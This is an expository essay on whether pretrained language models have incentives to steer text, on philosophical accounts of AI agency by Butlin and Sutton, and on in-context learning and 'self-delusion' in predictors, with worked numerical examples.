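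Other work from 2026 extends the approach or introduces reward earlier in training. *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts it to looped language models, which run the same layers repeatedly before they produce a token, and concentrates on tokens that are hard to predict. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) drops next-token rewards and instead trains checkpoints from the middle of pretraining on school mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. This worked for a model with a billion parameters after as few as 4 billion tokens of pretraining. Reward can therefore be introduced almost from the beginning of training, and most base models have had none because of how developers arrange the stages.

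### Whether a predictor gains by steering

A forecaster whose forecasts influence events can improve its record by making events easier to forecast. Whether pretraining gives a language model the same incentive depends on who wrote the text used to score its predictions.

Suppose two continuations are equally frequent at some point in the training documents. Continuation A begins a table of measurements, and the model's loss on the text after it is 3 bits, the same as for guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Continuation B begins a standard legal notice, and the model can predict the rest with zero loss. Let q be the probability the model assigns to B.

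Under teacher forcing, favouring B, the easy continuation, increases the loss. Half of the documents continue with A whatever the model predicts, so the later text adds an average of 1.5 bits. Only the loss on the choice between A and B depends on q. An accurate forecast of 50% adds 1 bit there, for a total of 2.5. A forecast of 90% for B adds 0.15 bits when B comes and 3.32 bits when A comes, which averages 1.74 and brings the total to 3.24.

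If the program scored the model on its own rollouts, the model would continue with B in a fraction q of cases, and the hard-to-predict table would appear only in the remaining 1 − q.

| Probability given to B | Average cost on real documents | Average cost on own rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 bits | 2.50 bits |
| 90% | 3.24 bits | 0.77 bits |
| 99% | 4.83 bits | 0.11 bits |

On its own rollouts, the model gets the highest reward by always choosing B. This is again the log-probability reward of Xu and colleagues, which is highest for a model that writes only the text it assigns the highest probability.

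The general rule is easier to see in the gradient. Let z be a piece of text, P(z) the probability that it appears in the data, and ℓ(z) the model's loss on it. If the weights influence both the data and the loss, the gradient of the average loss has two parts:

∇ Σ P(z) ℓ(z) = Σ P(z) ∇ℓ(z) + Σ ℓ(z) ∇P(z).

The sum containing ∇ℓ(z), the *prediction term*, improves the predictions for whatever text appears, while the sum containing ∇P(z), the *steering term*, changes which text appears. In pretraining, the corpus is fixed, so ∇P(z) is zero and only the prediction term remains. In reinforcement learning with a fixed reward, the reward for each outcome doesn't depend on the weights, so only the steering term remains. The two updates for a single token were still proportional because a single prediction can affect only which token the model samples.

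If the model in the example learns its task well, it gives B a probability of 50%, and sampling at a temperature of 1.0 produces B half the time. A base model can still steer a conversation, because human authors often try to influence their readers, and a model that predicts such authors well will write as they do. But it would have learned this from the text, since log loss doesn't reward a forecast for making later tokens easier to predict.

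### Preparing for later tokens

However, training a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can favour computations at one token position that don't help predict the next token. The network computes a set of internal values called *hidden states* at every position, and later positions can use the hidden states of earlier ones. When the model predicts token 40 badly, the gradient runs back through these connections and can change what the network computes at position 10, even if the change doesn't help predict token 11.

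Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for the traces of later tokens found in hidden states. One is *pre-caching*, where the network computes something now because it will be useful later, and the other is *breadcrumbs*, where whatever helps with the current token happens to help with later ones too. To test between them, they trained *myopic* models, in which the loss at one position cannot influence the computations at earlier positions. If pre-caching matters, a myopic model should predict less well than an ordinary one.

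"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" first tests pre-caching, in which a model computes information at one position for use at later ones, on an artificial task where it is clearly useful. The model read a series of random numbers. Usually it only had to return the latest number, but with probability p it had to return a sum of sines calculated from the previous ten. A two-layer network can compute this sum if it calculates each sine as the number arrives and stores the result. At p = 0.01, about 90% of the stored values would never be needed. The normally trained model stored them anyway and reached a loss of 0.096. The myopic model, whose training did not adjust earlier computations to reduce later losses, reached 1.10, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

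On ordinary text, the effect was small. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33. Blocking the gradients to earlier positions thus raised the loss about 6% as much as blocking access to those positions. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but Wu and colleagues continued training these models from existing checkpoints, so the comparison is less controlled.

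*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) later found a larger effect in a different setting. Very small models trained on simple children's stories had a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. The myopic models still represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the normally trained ones, so pre-caching must have helped with something other than simple syntax.

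Besides pre-caching, the researchers identified a second way for a network to learn features with no immediate use. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation that is useful at one position also takes place at others, which they call *circuit sharing*. In a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, they compared squares that affected which moves were legal next with squares that didn't. The gradient from the immediate prediction contributed nothing measurable to the model's knowledge of the irrelevant squares, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed. The model represented those squares less accurately than the relevant ones but better than chance.

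Even where pre-caching occurs, it may not explain a model's ability to predict later tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on later predictions were less useful than others for guessing tokens up to five places ahead. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. How far a model looks ahead depends on its task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on text from an artificial grammar mainly encoded information about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a graph encoded information about much later ones. Researchers often choose the distance themselves, as *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes of several earlier studies, including one that tested predictions four tokens ahead in GPT-2.

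This kind of planning makes hidden states useful for later predictions, but not outputs. Later positions read the earlier hidden states, but under teacher forcing they never receive the earlier forecasts, so a forecast of 90% for B still cannot prevent the table of measurements from appearing. Preparing for later tokens can slightly worsen the current forecast by using up capacity. Wu and colleagues (2024) estimated this effect by training a second GPT-2 that took its earlier hidden states from the first, so it could use its own capacity for the current token. Its loss was 3.26, compared with 3.28 for the first. This trade-off does not reward the model for favouring the continuation that is easier to predict.

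### Predictions that change the training data

The other qualification is that, after a model is released, web crawls bring text it wrote into later training data, so the next corpus depends partly on earlier predictions. A prediction that influences what it predicts is called *performative*. *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, established the topic in machine learning.

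In the example of the table and the legal notice, suppose that the model writes a tenth of the relevant text in the next corpus and people write the rest, still choosing B half the time. If the current model gives B a probability of 90%, B's share of the next corpus is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%. A new model trained on that corpus learns to forecast 54%. B's share of the following corpus is then 50.4%, and after a few more generations the forecast is back at 50%. This forecast is called *performatively stable* because a model trained on the data it helped produce would make the same forecast again.

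A developer who could choose q with its effect on the next corpus in mind would get a lower loss than the stable forecast gives by setting q to about 56%. That forecast would be slightly miscalibrated, but the extra legal notices would reduce the loss by more than the miscalibration increased it, and the total would fall from 2.50 bits to 2.49. If the model wrote half of the text, the best forecast would be about 90%, with a total loss of 2.0 bits. If it wrote everything, the best forecast would be 100%, as with its own rollouts.

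Ordinary pretraining doesn't find forecasts that score better by influencing later data. The training program treats each corpus as fixed and updates the model only to predict it better, even if an earlier version of the model wrote part of it. Training could reward that influence only if something in the process connected a forecast with its effect on later data.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a system of two networks, only one of which learns from its effect on the training data. A generator writes small computer programs, and a learner trains on their output by next-token prediction. The generator trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward for programs from which the learner makes progress. The learner's predictions therefore influence the text it trains on next, which they could not do with a fixed corpus. But the learner's update treats each batch of text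 as given, so nothing trains it to influence the generator.

Selection between models could favour those that influence the text they are later tested on, even if no gradient in training rewarded that influence. A company might release ten models in ten separate markets, wait a year and keep the one with the lowest loss on new text from its own market. A model that had made local writing more predictable would have an advantage. The company could remove that advantage by testing all ten on the same text, collected before their release.

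## Whether an agent must have learned from consequences

The philosopher Patrick Butlin holds in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that an agent's outputs must result from learning that is sensitive to their instrumental value. He denies that a base model is an agent because pretraining never reinforces a prediction for what it makes possible later. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the field's textbook, has argued in interviews that language models have no goals and do not learn from experience. The two positions overlap on base models but differ on systems that learned from reward and then stopped learning.

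### Butlin's instrumental view

Butlin starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske and sets aside accounts of agency designed for living things, such as the one that *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies to language models. Suppose a bird pecks at things as it explores and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the rewards connect that state to pecking. For Dretske, pecking at red pellets is an action because learning made this connection, and did so partly because the state occurs when red pellets are in view. A thermostat also has an internal state that occurs when the temperature is low and switches on the heating, but an engineer made that connection, so on his theory the thermostat is not an agent.

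Butlin objects that AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, passes Dretske's test. AlexNet assigns each image a probability for each of 1,000 categories. During training, a program compares AlexNet's output with the correct label and adjusts the weights. A pattern of activity comes to cause the output "panda" because it correlates with pictures of pandas. But AlexNet pursues no goal. Like a heart, it has a function without being an agent.

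The contrasting case is DQN (Deep Q-Network), a system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, with the game score as its reward. DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each move, the learning program shifts its estimate in the direction of the error

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, γ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state.

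Suppose the can-collecting robot has learned that searching with a high battery is worth 10, but its estimate for recharging is still 0. It recharges, receives a reward of 0 and finds its battery high. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If the program corrects half of the error each time, the estimate for recharging rises to 4.5, then to 6.75 after the next recharge, and eventually approaches 9, even though recharging never collects a can.

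AlexNet could not learn anything of this kind. Its label for one image has no effect on which image comes next, and its training would ignore such an effect if there were one. Butlin therefore proposes that an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Some of its outputs depend selectively on its inputs, and a process that includes learning brought this about.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs lead to later inputs influences the process, and the process functions to promote a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction with an environment.

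In an agent, the conditions have to work together, so that learning favours outputs because they contribute to success over a whole episode. If an engineer programs a robot with an efficient route through a maze, the robot's turns have instrumental value, but it has learned nothing. AlexNet has learned, but not from what its outputs made possible.

This test is stricter than the way reinforcement learning researchers use the word "agent". It generally excludes programs for bandit problems, which learn only which of several actions gives the most reward in a situation that never changes. It also excludes a planner that uses a programmer's model of the environment to search for the best policy, because the planner doesn't learn. It includes programs that learn such a model and use it to look several steps ahead. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further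 and argues that reinforcement learning systems that search ahead in this way may reasonably be said to act for reasons.

Butlin says that foundation models, meaning base models such as GPT-3, are not agents because they "do not learn to produce outputs for their instrumental value". Their outputs during training have no effect on their later inputs, so they cannot learn to exploit such effects. Butlin notes that the way people use these models makes this harder to see. The ability to prepare for later outputs would be useful in a rollout, but nothing in training favored that ability.

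Butlin also anticipates the finding that transformers compute information at earlier positions for use at later ones. A model might choose a word partly based on which words could follow it. If this served only to make the next word more likely to be right, and not to influence the model's later inputs, Butlin would still not call the model an agent.

Butlin gives history so much weight because he takes agency to involve standards of success. Natural selection preserved hearts for pumping blood, which makes pumping their function and allows a heart to malfunction. Learning from feedback can establish functions in a similar way. Goals also require a process that preserves outputs because they tend to bring greater reward over an episode. On this account, a base model's weights have the function of predicting text, but the model has no goal. Butlin grants that the word "goal" has other uses,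 such as when a person has a goal in mind.

### Sutton's case against language models

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton defined experience as doing things and seeing what happens. A language model learns instead from examples of what a person did in some situation. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. Sutton argued that language models have nothing comparable, so there is no right thing for them to say.

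Patel replied that language models do have a goal, next-token prediction. Sutton rejected this because prediction "doesn't change the world", meaning that predicting tokens does not influence which tokens arrive. This is accurate for teacher forcing, but not for a rollout.

Sutton also said that language models make no real prediction of what will happen. Patel pointed out that one can ask a model what a user is likely to say next. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said it would not be surprised if the user said something else, because it would not change as a result. Patel then suggested that next-token prediction is a prediction followed by an update on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world will respond.

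That reply fits an assistant better than a base model, because a base model also learns to predict users' messages and tools' results. During pretraining, it assigns a probability to "light rain" after the call to the weather service, and if the real transcript contains something it gave a low probability, the high loss changes its weights. These changes happen while the model has no influence on the text, and the weights are fixed by the time its outputs affect what it reads.

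| Activity | Outputs affect later inputs | Feedback changes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No | Yes |
| Scoring a person's text | No | No |
| Writing text or calling tools | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning over several steps | Yes | Yes |

Patel also argued that early pretraining is "very short-horizon RL", because the model guesses a token, sees the real one and adjusts. This is close to the bandit reading of pretraining, and it would not satisfy Butlin because he excludes bandits. Sutton replied that training data is not experience, because nothing in a system's normal life tells it which action it should have taken.

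Elsewhere in the interview, Sutton listed four parts of an agent: a policy, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a component that represents the current state, and a model of what each action will lead to. A sampled base model has a policy, and its hidden states represent the text so far. Its predictions of tool results are at least a partial model of consequences, although Sutton would dispute this because he thinks predicting what people say is different from predicting what will happen. The clearest gap is the value function, since log loss trains the network to estimate future reward only where this helps it predict the text.

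Sutton's objection that language models lack a goal does not apply to all of them. When Patel cited models trained by reinforcement learning to solve difficult mathematics problems, Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he argued that mathematics is a special case, because finding a proof is like planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

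### A policy frozen after training

Suppose a developer trains DQN until it plays well and then switches off the updates, leaving a fixed function from screens to joystick moves. Butlin considers two ways of classifying it. On the first, an agent is anything that can learn in the right way, so an untrained network that moves at random is already an agent, and the frozen network no longer is. On the second, an agent is anything that performs actions, which are outputs with the right kind of cause. The frozen network is then still an agent, because learning from reward explains its moves.

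Butlin finds the first approach somewhat attractive but chooses the second, which preserves the link between a system's history and the standards that apply to it. The second approach also begins with an account of action, which any theory of agency needs because some of an agent's outputs are not actions. On this approach, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

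Sutton considers continuing change much more important. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that "all learning is continual" and that it is odd that the field needs a special term for it. When an interviewer mentioned that current assistants store memories about their users and learn in context, he replied, "Their weights never change." Javed, his former student, had no objection to any amount of pretraining and post-training, but he thought it was a problem that learning stops once people begin to use the model.

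Javed illustrated the value of continued learning with people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A frozen policy could not adapt in a comparable way by changing its weights. If the can-collecting robot had a frozen policy and its battery wore down until a full charge lasted half as long, the robot would keep searching as though the battery were new, unless the policy already accounted for such changes.

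Some language models keep learning after release. Javed accepted the coding company Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, as an example, and thought its Composer model was another. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and then updates the shared policy in one batch. He called this inefficient, because one user cannot teach the model something specific without competing with everyone else. Updating on a single example tends to damage what a network already knows, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Sutton and Javed propose to solve it by giving each weight its own learned rate of change and by regularly adding new random units to the network. They founded Oak Lab, a company that plans to build such systems, so they have a commercial interest in the claim that present models lack something essential.

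In the podcast, Sutton's complaint is about learning and intelligence, and he does not discuss whether a frozen system counts as an agent. But combining his complaint with the textbook's phrase "learner and decision maker" would exclude the frozen DQN, as well as an assistant that had extensive reinforcement learning before its release. Butlin's view fits ordinary usage better on this point, because researchers still call a Go program an agent when it plays a match with fixed weights. Sutton's emphasis on learning is more useful for judging whether a system will cope with situations its training did not cover.

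The disagreement does not strengthen the case for counting a base model as an agent. Like the trained DQN, a base model is frozen when people use it, but its outputs do not come from earlier learning from reward.

### A supervised copy

Butlin's emphasis on history means that two networks can behave identically even though only one is an agent. Suppose an engineer records what the trained DQN does on every possible screen and uses supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. Butlin says that only the original is an agent. The original learned each move because it was useful, whereas the copy learned it only because it was the correct answer in the training data. The move's usefulness affected only how that data arose.

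This resembles the puzzle of the *swampman*, an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Theories that require a history of learning imply that the swampman is not an agent at first. Butlin accepts this and rejects defining action instead by its immediate causes, such as reasoning at the time. Such a definition would have trouble distinguishing DQN from AlexNet, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output.

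Suppose the engineer instead duplicates DQN's weight file and runs it on another computer. It would be strange to deny that the duplicate is an agent, although it has never received a reward itself. One could say that it inherits the original's history, since reward shaped its weights. But reward also shaped, less directly, the behaviour that the supervised copy learned. Butlin can answer that the process that set the supervised copy's weights was itself insensitive to instrumental value, while the duplicate's weights were copied without any new learning. This distinction is consistent, but it means that two systems with the same behaviour, derived in both cases from learning through reward, can be classified differently because of how an engineer transferred that behaviour.

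If the aim is to predict what a system will do, an exact copy should be treated the same way as the original. In practice, copies trained by supervised learning are inexact, because an engineer can record the original's behaviour in only some of the possible situations. Two networks that behave the same way in those situations may behave differently in others, so knowing how each one learned can still help predict its behaviour.

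Base models are partial copies of this kind. Their training text includes writing by people who learned from consequences and, in some recent corpora, reasoning traces from reward-trained models such as R1. A base model can pick up habits from this text, like checking a calculation before relying on it, that are useful in the same way as the supervised copy's moves. Butlin would say the model has such a habit because it was in the text.

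### A record of other agents' actions and results

The copy learned only which action went with which screen. A transcript of an agent at work also records what happened after each action. Whether this is enough depends on which part of Butlin's second condition we consider.

Suppose another can-collecting robot kept a logbook of 100 days that began with a low battery. Each day, the robot either waited for cans or recharged first, and it noted in the logbook whether the day turned out well.

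| First action | Days | Good days |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80 | 8 |
| Recharge | 20 | 12 |

A model trained to predict the logbook will learn that the robot recharges 20% of the time, so when sampled at a temperature of 1.0, the model will also recharge 20% of the time. Log loss trains it to predict the robot's bad choices as well as its good ones. A Q-learning program could train on a fuller version of the same logbook, with every state, action, reward and next state, and learn to recharge whenever the battery is low. Its update uses the formula above, regardless of who chose the action. Researchers call learning from recorded data in this way *offline* reinforcement learning.

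Offline learning casts doubt on a claim Butlin makes in addition to the two conditions, that a language-producing system cannot choose an output for the sake of later ones unless its outputs affected its inputs during training. The offline Q-learner had no such training, because someone else's actions produced all of its data. It still learned the instrumental value of recharging, and it appears to meet both of the numbered conditions. A system can therefore learn about consequences from a record of another agent's influence as well as from its own influence during training.

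The base model meets only half of the second condition. Information about the results of actions influences its training, since it must predict the results in the transcript. But the training does not function to promote good results over bad ones. Sutton would presumably reject the offline learner too, or at least require it to keep learning, because he defines experience as what happens in a system's own life.

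A prompt can supply some of the missing preference. Suppose each logbook entry began with "good day" or "bad day", followed by the robot's actions. Of the 20 good days, 12 began with recharging. A model that has learned these frequencies will recharge 60% of the time when its prompt begins with "good day", although the robot recharged on only 20% of days overall. Recharging becomes more likely because it tended to precede good results. The preference for a good day comes from whoever wrote the prompt, and the method works only to the extent that the logbook's correlations reflect what recharging causes.

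Developers can also build the preference into the corpus by keeping only the successful records, as the NVIDIA team did with its transcripts. A model trained on the 20 good days alone would recharge 60% of the time without any special prompt. Filtering and training, taken together, would then respond to results. Butlin could say that the developers supplied this sensitivity and the model only imitated the records they kept. But if the model had produced the attempts itself, filtering them by success and training it on the successful ones would be a simple form of reinforcement learning.

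### Learning within the prompt

A language model can change its behaviour during a conversation without any change to its weights. Patel raised this point against Sutton, giving the example of a model that abandons a wrong approach to a mathematics problem and tries another. Javed answered a similar point in the Sequoia Capital podcast by saying that new context changes the model's state. The model learned during training how to use such information in its next prediction, and it learns nothing further when the information arrives.

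The distinction between state and weights is real in engineering, but it is less secure as a definition of learning. The policy definition implies that every learning program, seen from outside, is a fixed function from histories to action probabilities. A program that stores its experience as numbers in a table can respond to it in the same way as one that stores it as text in a prompt. The practical differences are that a context window has limited room and loses its contents unless something saves them. Sutton also doubts that context can replace the process that formed the model's concepts. Asked whether changing a small number of weights would be enough, he said that the structuring and concept formation that created the model should continue after release.

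Butlin later gave learning within the prompt a more important role. *The Agency in Language Agents*, a paper for *Inquiry*, is about systems that combine a language model with other components so that it can interact with an environment. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, it is not obvious that these systems are agents, because they choose their outputs by querying language models. The course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, which date the paper to 2024, report that Butlin now counts an entity as an agent if and only if it can produce outputs that its sensitivity to instrumental value may explain. A system has this sensitivity if information about goals leads it to change itself in ways that make it better at reaching them over several steps of interaction. A single lucky change does not count, and neither does behaviour that comes wholly from a designer's knowledge.

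The slides give verdicts on four cases. Chatbots without any fine-tuning are borderline, and the answer depends on whether their in-context learning is systematic enough. Chatbots trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback count as agents, though their training rewards replies to single prompts and not whole conversations. The reward still makes them sensitive to the instrumental value of individual tokens, since an early token affects the rest of the reply. Butlin also counts the 25 characters in a simulated town as agents. Each consists of a language model with a stored memory, a list of goals and a routine for reflecting on recent events. The clearest case is Reflexion, in which a language model evaluates its own attempts and uses the evaluation in later ones.

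This is a considerable change for untuned models, for which Butlin's answer in 2022 was a plain no. The answer now depends on how well models learn from results in their prompts, which is an empirical question.

Ethan Brooks and colleagues ran an early test with a base model in *Large Language Models can Implement Policy Iteration* (2023). Their method, In-Context Policy Iteration, stores a record of the system's interactions with a task. Before each move, a program takes examples from the record and uses them to prompt the language model to predict the reward and next state for each available action. The program then has the model predict further actions and their results, adds up the predicted rewards and chooses the action with the highest total. The real result is added to the record, which improves later predictions. Brooks and colleagues tried five models on six small tasks, including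 a maze and simplified versions of two arcade games. Only the largest version of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, learned consistently.

These tasks take several steps, so success requires actions that are useful for what they lead to. The weights never changed, and all the learning was in the stored record. But the surrounding program compared the totals and picked the highest, so the preference for reward came from the program. In 2022, Butlin described a hypothetical chatbot, built on a foundation model, that is good at predicting how a user will respond. It could take instrumental actions if it could also evaluate possible future states of the conversation and use both abilities to choose what to do. In this experiment, Codex made the predictions and the program did the evaluating and choosing, so only the two together fit that description.

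Later experiments relied more on the model itself. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), by Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues, tested models on bandit problems in which they chose the actions directly. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and received a summary of past results that another program had prepared. *Reward Is Enough* (2025), by Kefan Song and colleagues, reported better results with newer models. After each response, the model received a numerical score, and its next prompt contained all its earlier responses and their scores. The responses improved as this record grew, on tasks that included arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments.

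These two studies are weaker evidence about base models than the Codex experiment, because they used models that had already been post-trained. The simulated science experiments fit Butlin's criterion better than the arithmetic puzzles do, because the model must carry out steps that make later steps possible. Repeated attempts at the same arithmetic puzzle are a bandit problem at the level of whole responses, since one attempt does not change the puzzle.

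A network trained on a fixed corpus can also learn by trial and error, as Michael Laskin and colleagues showed in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They recorded the complete learning histories of reinforcement learning programs, from clumsy early attempts to skilled later ones, and trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. When the transformer acted in new tasks of the same type, it improved from one episode to the next without any change to its weights. It had acquired a procedure for learning from the effects of its actions, even though its own actions had no effect on its training data.

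This result conflicts with Butlin's 2022 claim that such a system cannot learn to exploit the effects of its outputs, but it does not show that the training promoted reward. The transformer improved because the recorded programs improved, and the same training would have taught it to get worse if they had steadily got worse. The revised criterion depends only on what the system can do now, so the transformer can count as an agent whatever its training was for. An ordinary base model has seen records of learning that are far less orderly, mixed with a lot of text in which nobody learns anything. How reliably it improves may depend on which of these its prompt resembles.

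## What goes wrong when a predictor treats its own actions as evidence

A model that learns from its prompt treats the text in it as evidence about its situation, but during a rollout the model wrote some of that text itself. If a food critic recommends a restaurant, a listener can infer that the critic has probably eaten well there. A model that samples the same recommendation has learned nothing about the restaurant, but its next prediction may be the same as if a critic had written it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this error *self-delusion* and traces it to the difference between predicting an expert's action and choosing an action.

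### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes. One contains a prize, worth +1, and the other a frog, worth −1. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, which is equally likely to be 1 or 2. An expert who knows θ always opens the one with the prize. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out θ.

Before the expert acts, the model correctly gives each box a probability of ½. Suppose the expert then opens box 1, so the action a is 1. By Bayes' rule,

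P(θ=1 | a=1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The 1 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were there, and the 0 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 2. The model therefore predicts the prize with certainty, and it is right, because this expert never opens the wrong box.

Now suppose a program samples the box from the model's own distribution and again draws box 1. The network receives the same input as before, so it again predicts with certainty that the prize is there. But the draw didn't depend on where the prize was, and the true chance is one half. If the program had drawn box 2, the model would have predicted the prize there with the same certainty.

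The correct calculation treats the draw as an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside, so that its value is no evidence about its usual causes. The notation is do(a). If the program draws box 1 with probability q wherever the prize is, then

P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½.

The probability of the prize is then 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The two calculations differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action. Someone watching the expert should include it, but someone choosing an action without knowing θ should leave it out. If box 1 turns out to contain the frog, the intervention rule puts the prize in box 2 with certainty. Conditioning on the action gives 0/0 because no expert ever found a frog, so the records do not determine what the model predicts next.

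Ortega and colleagues also simulate a bandit problem with five arms, where the expert makes mistakes. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing.

| Situation | Probability that arm 3 is best |
|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% |
| After the failure, with the pull counted as evidence | 33% |
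| After the failure, with the pull treated as an intervention | 8% |

Counting the pull as evidence multiplies the odds of arm 3 being best, against any other arm, by 6, and the failure multiplies them by ⅓, so each failed pull doubles them. The paper shows three 20-round runs for each rule. With conditioning, the predictor settled on the best arm in one run, pulled a bad arm 19 times for five rewards in all in another, and pulled a different bad arm 14 times in the third. With interventions, it tried several arms in all three runs and was mostly pulling the best one by the end.

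### When the error does not arise

Standard reinforcement learning avoids self-delusion because its model of the environment, p(s′, r | s, a), doesn't assign a probability to the action. The action only selects which distribution over results applies, so a learner using this model updates its beliefs on the result and leaves out the factor P(a | θ). A learner that opens boxes itself also sees the results of its choices. Over many episodes, it finds the prize half the time, and its estimate of each box's value settles near 0, the average of +1 and −1.

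Using reward isn't enough to avoid the error. If a Q-learning program trained offline on the expert's records, every choice in its data would be followed by +1, and it would learn that both boxes are worth +1.

The error also disappears when the model can observe whatever the expert knew. If the records include θ, the expert's choice adds no information about where the prize is, so conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many domains because the observations reveal enough about the task. In the umbrella exchange, for example, the forecast is in the text before the model makes its recommendation. The error would return if the people who wrote the training transcripts had also looked out of the window, because the model would then treat its own sampled "take an umbrella" as evidence of rain.

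A predictor is right to condition on its own action when the action creates the fact in question. Ortega and colleagues mention a version of the game in which choosing a box determines where the prize is. Similarly, if a model writes in a story that a ship's captain has a limp, the captain has a limp, and later sentences should agree. Treating its own text as evidence also helps the model settle on one character during a rollout.

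*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that can't identify the author of a real research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the model then predicts text in which Maxwell is the author. The model receives a sequence of tokens, and nothing in ordinary pretraining marks which ones it generated.

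### Training signals that could correct it

Ortega and colleagues propose training with two kinds of signal. For observations they use ordinary log loss, which they call *factual teaching*. For actions they use *counterfactual teaching*, which works as follows:

1. The model samples an action, which goes into the history.
2. An expert who knows θ reveals what it would have done at that point.
3. The program computes the model's log loss on the expert's action.
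4. The program discards the expert's action, and the environment responds to the model's.

In the resulting histories, the box the model opened contains the prize only half the time, so log loss on the contents trains the model to predict a probability of ½. Teacher forcing cannot have this effect because it keeps the expert's action in the history and discards the model's.

The proposal needs an expert who knows the hidden facts and is available throughout training. Recorded demonstrations won't do, because if the model opens box 2 and the recorded expert opened box 1, the record doesn't show what the model would have found. A different record in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't show it either, since the prize was in a different place that day. More records of the same kind don't help, and Ortega and colleagues leave the offline case as an open problem. In language, either party in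 a conversation might produce any given token, so a model would also have to learn each token in two versions, one for text it receives and one for text it generates.

Douglas and colleagues show that a model can also correct the error by training on the results of its own actions, without an expert. They tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and five change. They first trained a small transformer on games played by experts who knew the whole code, so whenever an expert flipped one of the five variable switches, the new position was correct. The model therefore became overconfident that its own flips would open the lock. They then trained it on its own attempts, labelled with whether the lock had opened.

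This second stage reduced one measure of the gap between predicted and true chances of success from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so it had mainly learned to stop predicting success when it was guessing. The expert games were still useful, because a model trained only on random play reached 0.05% accuracy.

### Asking for a good outcome

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turns a predictor into a policy by conditioning its predictions on a target return. The training sequences alternate between the return still to come, the state and the action. To use the model, a designer enters a high target return, and the model predicts the action that would go with it. After each step, the program reduces the target by the reward received.

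Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing the target is itself an action. The model nevertheless conditions on it as though someone had reported how the episode turned out. In an example by Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, there are three actions, which appear equally often in the records. A safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5, and the other gamble never pays exactly 1. Among the records with a return of 1, two thirds contain the safe action and one third contain the first gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time, for an average of

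⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17.

More data does not help, because the records that match the target include only the lucky gambles. Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably reach a target if and only if conditioning on the target leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. Their method groups the records so that a record's group gives no information about luck, then conditions on each group's average return. It earned the full 1.0 on the gambling task.

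Even without bad luck, a model can go wrong by predicting its own later moves from someone else's record. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Choosing diamonds every time wins. Starting with hearts wins half the time, whatever comes next, and any other sequence loses. Suppose the records come from players who choose at random. One eighth of them win with three diamonds, and a quarter win after starting with hearts. A model that learns from these records and is asked for a win will therefore start with diamonds only a third of the time. Yet diamonds is the better start for this model, because when asked for a win it would go on to choose diamonds twice more, which the random players who started with diamonds did only a quarter of the time.

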